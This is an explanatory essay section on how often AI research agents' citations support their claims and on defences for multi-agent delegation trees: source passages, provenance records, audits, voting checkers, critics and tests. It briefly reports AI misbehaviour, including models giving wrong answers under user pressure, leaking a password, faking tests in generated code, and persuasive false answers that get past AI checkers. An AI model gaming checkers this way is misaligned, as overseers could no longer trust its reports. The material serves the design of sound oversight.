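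### How often AI citations support the sentence

AI research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by opening the pages they cited and having another model check them. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the facts in the sentences that cited them only 39–77% of the time.

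More searching made the citations less accurate. When the researchers allowed GPT-5.4 two uses of its tools, such as web searches, 79% of its citations supported the facts they were cited for. With 150 uses, only 17% did. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the problem.

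Other studies give quite different numbers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40–80%, while one of the benchmarks discussed in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found 78–94%. The numbers differ partly because researchers count different things. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) scored one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, in two ways on the same 50 questions. About 88% of AI-Q's citations were sound, but only 65% of the sentences that needed support had it. The second figure is lower because it also counts missing citations as failures.

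Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors through teams of agents. On a smaller set of questions, 59% of AI-Q's sentences had proper support, compared with 29% for a second system and 7% for a third. Many of the sentences without proper support may still have been true. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were claims that the agent's own material didn't support, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

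In one case, a search tool summarised several articles about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases, which none of the articles said. A research agent repeated this claim and linked to two of the articles. The main agent then put a milder version in the final report, with three links. Both agents had accurately reported what they received, so a reader could have caught the mistake only by opening the articles, not by comparing each agent's report with the message it was based on.

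Exact quotations solve only part of the problem, because a genuine quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models answer medical questions from official guidelines and quote the guidelines for every claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation supported taking aspirin but didn't specify when to start.

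The missing support was usually nearby, which makes this result less alarming. When the researchers searched the rest of the sections the model had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85%. The quotations hardly ever contradicted the claims. Some other models did much better with quotations alone, and the best fully supported 78% of its claims that way. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may cite more carefully.

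### What a citation has to allow

Grounding means checking an answer against something outside the tree's own messages, such as a source text, a calculation or an experiment. A citation is a kind of provenance, which is a record of where a claim came from and who changed it. It helps ground a claim only if a reader can use it to carry out a check that the claim might fail.

To check a claim, the reader has to be able to reach the original evidence. In Greenberg's network, many citations led to a review that repeated the belief, and then to another review. *Micropublications*, which builds on Greenberg's work, proposes a format that lets readers trace each claim to the data and methods behind it. The reader also has to check that the source supports the claim, not only that it exists. *MagTrace* (2026) reports that when a model answered from memory and cited a real paper with a readable abstract,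 the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time.

The reader must then be able to compare the source with the whole sentence, including how certain it sounds. The phrase "may represent early changes", for example, doesn't support a claim that the changes come first. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* points out that people find this kind of error harder to spot than a wrong date or a misspelt name.

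The reader also needs access to the text around the quotation, since a few more paragraphs would have settled the question about the high-school activists. Contrary evidence is harder to find, because a writer who overlooked it can't cite it. Somebody has to search for it separately, preferably somebody other than the writer.

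## Defences that tie answers to sources and tests

Designers can check answers against something outside the tree, either at the bottom, at the merges, or just before an answer goes up. In the earlier model, with w at 1.5 and two answers per merge, the check after each merge has to catch more than one in six false answers, or false answers keep becoming more common. Some of the defences below can catch false answers, while others only keep messages intact or make them easier to trace, which helps against drift but does not stop selection.

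### Source text at the merges

The reader at a merge can receive passages from the original document along with the summaries. Ou and Lapata found that this reduced mistakes about a novel, and they compared three ways of choosing the passages. In the first, a program picked out the most important sentences. In the second, it used the summary as a search query. In the third, the model cited numbered passages as it wrote, and the most cited ones went up with the summary.

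Whether the passages accompanied the summaries or replaced them mattered more. When the merges received key sentences without the summaries, 49% of the claims about the novel were correct, compared with 73% for both together and 59% for an ordinary tree. Passages alone filled the merges with casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. Two automatic measures that compare a summary with its source generally gave this version higher scores, so a designer who relied on them would have picked the worse method.

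The benefit was smaller in the larger tests, where adding key sentences improved the match with experts' summaries by 1.4 to 3.4 points out of 100. The passages were about as long as the summaries, so including them roughly doubled the text in each merge.

This defence can catch contamination and drift, and it gives readers some grounds to reject a persuasive mistake. But in Ou and Lapata's design, higher merges could choose only from passages that lower ones had chosen. If the lowest merges leave out the footnote about the dam's old table, it can't reappear later. A search based on the spillway note would probably find the table of gates and miss the footnote. Readers therefore need to be able to open the whole document, and even that may not be enough. In the telephone-game experiments, people corrected facts after seeing the original but kept most of the slant.

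### A fixed message format

A designer can also require every node to write in the same format. Zeng tested whether this prevents drift. A program wrote briefs about software, emergencies and deliveries, each with twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task or how many days remained. A model then rewrote each brief six times, seeing only the previous version each time.

The table shows how many facts still appeared word for word when a very small model did the rewriting.

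| Format | After one handover | After six |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact, name and number | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| A form with six fixed headings | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| A list of labels and values | 72.5% | 59.3% |

The small model lost many facts when it first filled in the form, but few after that. Zeng suggests that fixed headings help preserve facts by giving each one a set place. But the only format with fixed headings was JSON, a common data format, so the model may have kept the facts because it knew JSON well from training.

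With a much stronger model, the format hardly mattered. When simply told to keep everything, the model preserved all the facts through six handovers and used 26% fewer tokens than it did with the form. Adding a question for it to answer at each step made its messages 24–53% longer but changed the share of facts preserved by less than two percentage points. Zeng thinks other chains lost much more because their models had to transform the information instead of repeating it.

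Zeng then tested what happens to a mistake. After the small model's third handover, a program replaced one person's name with a wrong one in a copy of the chain. The wrong name survived three more handovers in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, while the right name survived in 86–100% of the untouched copies. The wrong name caused no detectable damage to the other facts.

The test shows that faithful copying preserves errors as well as facts. Nothing else in the brief could have revealed the right name, so the test can't tell us whether a good format would help a model notice a contradiction. A form with a space for each source's date might keep the footnote about the dam from being lost. But like word-for-word quotation, it could also strengthen selection by preserving the spillway note's appeal.

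### Provenance and withdrawal

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through five successive calls to small models. In one version, each call received only the text. In the other, it also received a record of the claim's source, evidence and history, and of whether anything supported it. When the same model made every call, 63% of the claims kept their original meaning without the record and 97% with it. With five different models, the figures were 31% and 96%.

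Some of this gain may come from the format, because the record kept the claim in its own field, where it was easy to copy. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of the record separately. The record also didn't verify any of the claims, which all lacked enough evidence at the start and had no more by the end.

A record could also include a probability, so that a guess isn't presented with the same confidence as a measurement. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes rating each agent that passed on a claim, as well as examining the claim itself. The proposal is modelled on how Islamic scholars assessed the people who handed down sayings of the Prophet Muhammad.

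Using provenance to decide which claims to accept is harder. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared memory and tried different rules for what could enter it. Another model then answered a question using only that memory.

Some rules required two separate sources and tried to ignore copies. They stopped word-for-word copies of a false claim, but when the copy was reworded, the final answer was false in 65–72% of cases. They also rejected at least 87% of the true claims. A rule that trusted only official sources held false answers to 6–9% overall, but the rate rose to 70% when the researchers labelled a reworded false copy as an official document.

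Even a rule that used a perfect record of who had copied whom accepted a false claim 95% of the time if two separate sources supported it. The spillway note could pass most of these rules, because it comes from the engineers' own table.

Provenance is more useful once somebody has found a mistake. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that records which claims each new claim came from. When someone withdraws a claim, the system also withdraws the beliefs that depend on it, sets aside affected summaries for rewriting, and flags irreversible actions. Across five models, it completed 76–96% of 90 test tasks, and it did better than eight other systems with four of those models. Without the repair step, success fell by about eleven percentage points. MemTX used up to 14% more tokens than the other systems.

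The repair follows only the links that agents have recorded. When agents copied private information into a shared summary without naming its source, all nine systems failed every test.

Withdrawing a claim also requires a record of what it replaced. *MoM* (2026) reports a test in which a memory system always recovered the original fact after a mistaken update if it had kept the old version, and never if it hadn't. So the mayor should keep the eight losing notes. If she later learns that the gates are gone, she can repeat the merges without the spillway note.

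### Random audits

An audit follows an answer down the tree to the page it came from and compares the two. If a fraction f of the paths contain a fault, n random audits find at least one with probability

1 − (1−f)^n.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this formula to plan checks on whether researchers understand the work AI has done for them. A 90% chance of finding a fault requires 9 audits if a quarter of the work is faulty and 45 if 5% is.

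The size of the tree hardly affects these numbers. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) makes the same point about stored files, where the number of samples needed depends mainly on the share of files that are damaged. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calculates that if a tenth of a computation's 1,000 blocks have been tampered with, checking ten blocks has about a 65% chance of revealing it. It adds that the risk of discovery deters cheats, but that wouldn't help much in a tree of honest helpers who don't know they are wrong.

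Audits are good at finding common faults, whatever their cause, but poor at finding rare ones. If 1% of the bottom answers are false, an auditor must check 230 of them to have a 90% chance of finding a false one. Measuring w by audit would take far more checks, because the auditor would need about 200 merges that received one true and one false answer to distinguish a w of 1.5 from a w of 1 reliably. In a tree that combines answers in pairs, only about 2% of the bottom merges would receive such a mix, so the auditor would have to examine about 10,000. Planting known false answers in practice questions and counting how often they win would take much less work.

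More auditing can make things worse if reviewers are scarce. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) simulated a single auditor with a heavy workload. Auditing 40% of cases produced enough evidence for a decision in 165 of 200 runs, but auditing every case never did, because the auditor fell an average of 13,005 cases behind.

### Checkers that vote

Several checkers can vote on an answer before an agent passes it up the tree. In Watts and Sokol's maths test, pressure from a user led a small model to answer wrongly 62% of the time. When six copies of the model voted on each answer, wrong answers fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In another test, a customer-service model revealed a password 22% of the time without checkers and 3.2% with them.

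Voting protects against contamination and selection if the checkers' mistakes are mostly independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families answered questions about how two short texts relate. On three sets of 1,000 questions each, the nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent voters.

On one set, all nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one question. When they all agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8% on that set, roughly matching the panel's 72.0%, and beat the panel on the other two sets. Giving better models more weight didn't help much.

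*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors. Someone who can afford nine AI checkers might do better to use two and spend the rest of the money on a person who reads the source.

### A critic for the leading answer

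A critic makes the best case against the leading answer before it moves up the tree. In Khan and colleagues' debates, an opponent's reply cut w by half or more. At the mayor's merges, the obvious critic is the writer of the best losing note, but she has read different pages and would need to read the winner's as well.

The shared-memory tests by Li and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to repeat a false claim alone when it can also see a true alternative. When the memory held one false claim and no competing claim, the model answering from that memory stated the false claim as fact 97–99% of the time. When the memory also held a true claim, only 15% of answers gave the false claim alone, and another 29% gave both. With three or more false claims and one true claim, 42% of answers gave only false ones. The tests did not include a critic, and an official source had confirmed the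 true claims, so a critic in a real delegation tree would probably have a harder job.

A critic mainly counters the selection of persuasive but false answers. Using one adds an extra reading of the winning answer's pages and a written reply to each merge. Elasky and colleagues' tests suggest that one round of criticism is enough, and that it helps only if the critic recognises errors better than the judge does. A persuasive critic can also get a true answer rejected, and Xie and colleagues warn that adding critics can disrupt the flow of useful information.

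### Calculations, code and experiments

A calculation gives the same result however well somebody argues about it. If a bottom reader sends up a short program with an answer, any node above can rerun the program. This would help with the note about seepage, because a program can compare six years of readings in a moment.

Suppose a test passes 95% of true answers and 5% of false ones. Passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is false by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. With very many answers per merge, one such test at each layer would offset any w below 19. Such tests would also catch contamination and drift, as long as the mistake affects the result.

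No experiment seems to have compared delegation trees that differ only in whether they use such tests. The case for the tests rests on the arithmetic and on indirect evidence, such as the wartime rumours that stayed accurate when soldiers could ask an officer.

Somebody also has to choose the test, and people tend to avoid tests they expect to fail. Bodkin and colleagues list faked tests among the problems that reviewers can miss if they don't read AI-written code carefully, so the writer of an answer shouldn't be the only one to test it. A test may also answer only part of the question. A visit to the dam would show that the gates are gone, but not whether seepage or the cracked pier is the greater danger. Rerunning a program costs almost nothing, but drilling into the dam could cost more than the rest of the inquiry.

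### Fewer layers and narrower answers

A wide, shallow tree gives selection fewer chances to act, as in the earlier model, and needs fewer checks. Two layers of 32-way merges contain only 33 merges, compared with 1,023 in ten layers of pairs. However, each check must then catch about a third of the false answers to reach the threshold, and readers have to compare 32 notes at once, which they may do badly.

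Using fewer layers may do less to prevent drift. In Cao and Dou's single-model chains without records, 25% of claims changed meaning at the first step and only another 12% over the next four. Stopping after two steps would have lowered the total by six percentage points. Avoiding a weak model may matter more. In the mixed chain, the share of unchanged claims fell from 79% to 42% at the fourth step, which used the model Mistral 7B. But the order of the models never varied, so some of that damage may have begun earlier.

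A designer can also restrict what an answer may contain. The mayor's form might allow only one weakness, its page number and the evidence for it. A middle reader would discard a note telling her to evacuate the valley, because it doesn't answer the question. This handles Wentworth's example of an urgent, unrequested message with almost no extra work, but it hasn't been properly tested.

The restriction would also block a true emergency warning. A separate route could send emergency warnings to someone who can inspect the dam instead of to the next merge. Even then, the restriction would not block the spillway note, because the note answers exactly the question the mayor asked.

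### A ten-layer tree with several defences

If a tree merges 1,024 bottom answers in pairs over ten layers, with w = 1.5, and 1% of the bottom answers are false, the top answer is false 5.9% of the time. Suppose a tenth of the false answers resemble the spillway note, in that the page they cite supports them and only another part of the source shows they are wrong.

One possible check is an AI checker that sees the answer and the cited page. Suppose it approves 73% of true answers and 21% of ordinary false ones, as Watts and Sokol's checkers did, but approves false answers like the spillway note as often as true ones. A rejection leads to a fresh attempt. In the other check, a source reading, somebody studies the surrounding document and, at a guess, replaces 80% of false answers of either kind with true ones.

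| Checks | Added work | False answers at the top |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.9% |
| AI checker after every merge | 1,023 AI checks | 0.6% |
| AI checker after every merge, source reading after one merge in four | 1,023 AI checks and about 256 source readings | 0.07% |
| AI checker in the last three layers only | 7 AI checks | 0.7% |
| Source reading in the last three layers only | 7 source readings | 0.05% |

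The AI checker easily passes the threshold for ordinary false answers, which almost disappear. But the share of answers like the spillway note still grows by about 20% a layer, from 0.1% to 0.6%. A check has to reach the threshold separately for each kind of false answer, and a good average can hide a kind that the check never catches.

Reading the sources after 21% of merges would just reach the threshold for both kinds, because 80% of 21% is slightly more than one in six. Reading them after a quarter of merges leaves some margin and adds roughly a quarter to the bottom readers' work. The AI checks also add work, since the checker would reject about 280 of the 1,023 merged answers on the first attempt, and nearly all of those would be true.

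The defences in the last two rows take much less work and do almost as well or better. As long as false answers are rare, a check reduces their share by the same proportion at any layer, and there are far fewer answers to check near the top. Seven source readings add less than 1% to the bottom readers' work. The table omits the fixed format and the provenance record because they don't catch false answers themselves, but without them a reader near the top might not know which pages to open.

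This saving is possible only if the readers near the top have true alternatives to fall back on. In a much deeper tree, false answers might have replaced nearly all the true ones before the last layers, so the threshold at every layer still matters. The readers must also make different mistakes. If all seven source readings missed the same fifth of false answers, about 1.2% of the answers at the top would be false instead of 0.05%.

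The merges must also choose between answers instead of adding them up. A total repair cost depends on every figure below it, so a reader at the top can't verify it by tracing one path.

### What nobody can check cheaply

Some answers have no source or test that can settle them in time. If a mayor asks whether a dam will fail within thirty years, a checker can verify the flood records and the calculations, and can look at how accurate the forecaster's past predictions were, but nobody can verify the forecast itself until it is too late.

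Value judgments are different because more evidence may never settle them. Readers might agree on the cost of repairs and the effect on fish, yet disagree about whether to repair the dam or remove it. Even choosing the "most serious weakness" requires a judgment about how to compare a likely small leak with an unlikely disaster. For such questions, a merge could send up the range of forecasts, or each main option with the reasons for it, instead of picking a winner. This leaves less room for selection but gives the mayor more to read.

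A checker can also be persuaded. Asking for fresh attempts until one passes selects for whatever convinces the checker. If a checker approves 5% of ordinary false answers but 90% of those like the spillway note, one round of checking multiplies the ratio of the second kind to the first by 18.

One precaution is to show the checker the claim and the source but not the argument. In Watts and Sokol's maths test, the checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, not the user's pressure, yet they still approved some wrong answers. Hiding the argument can also make checking harder, because a checker may need it to understand why a surprising answer is right.
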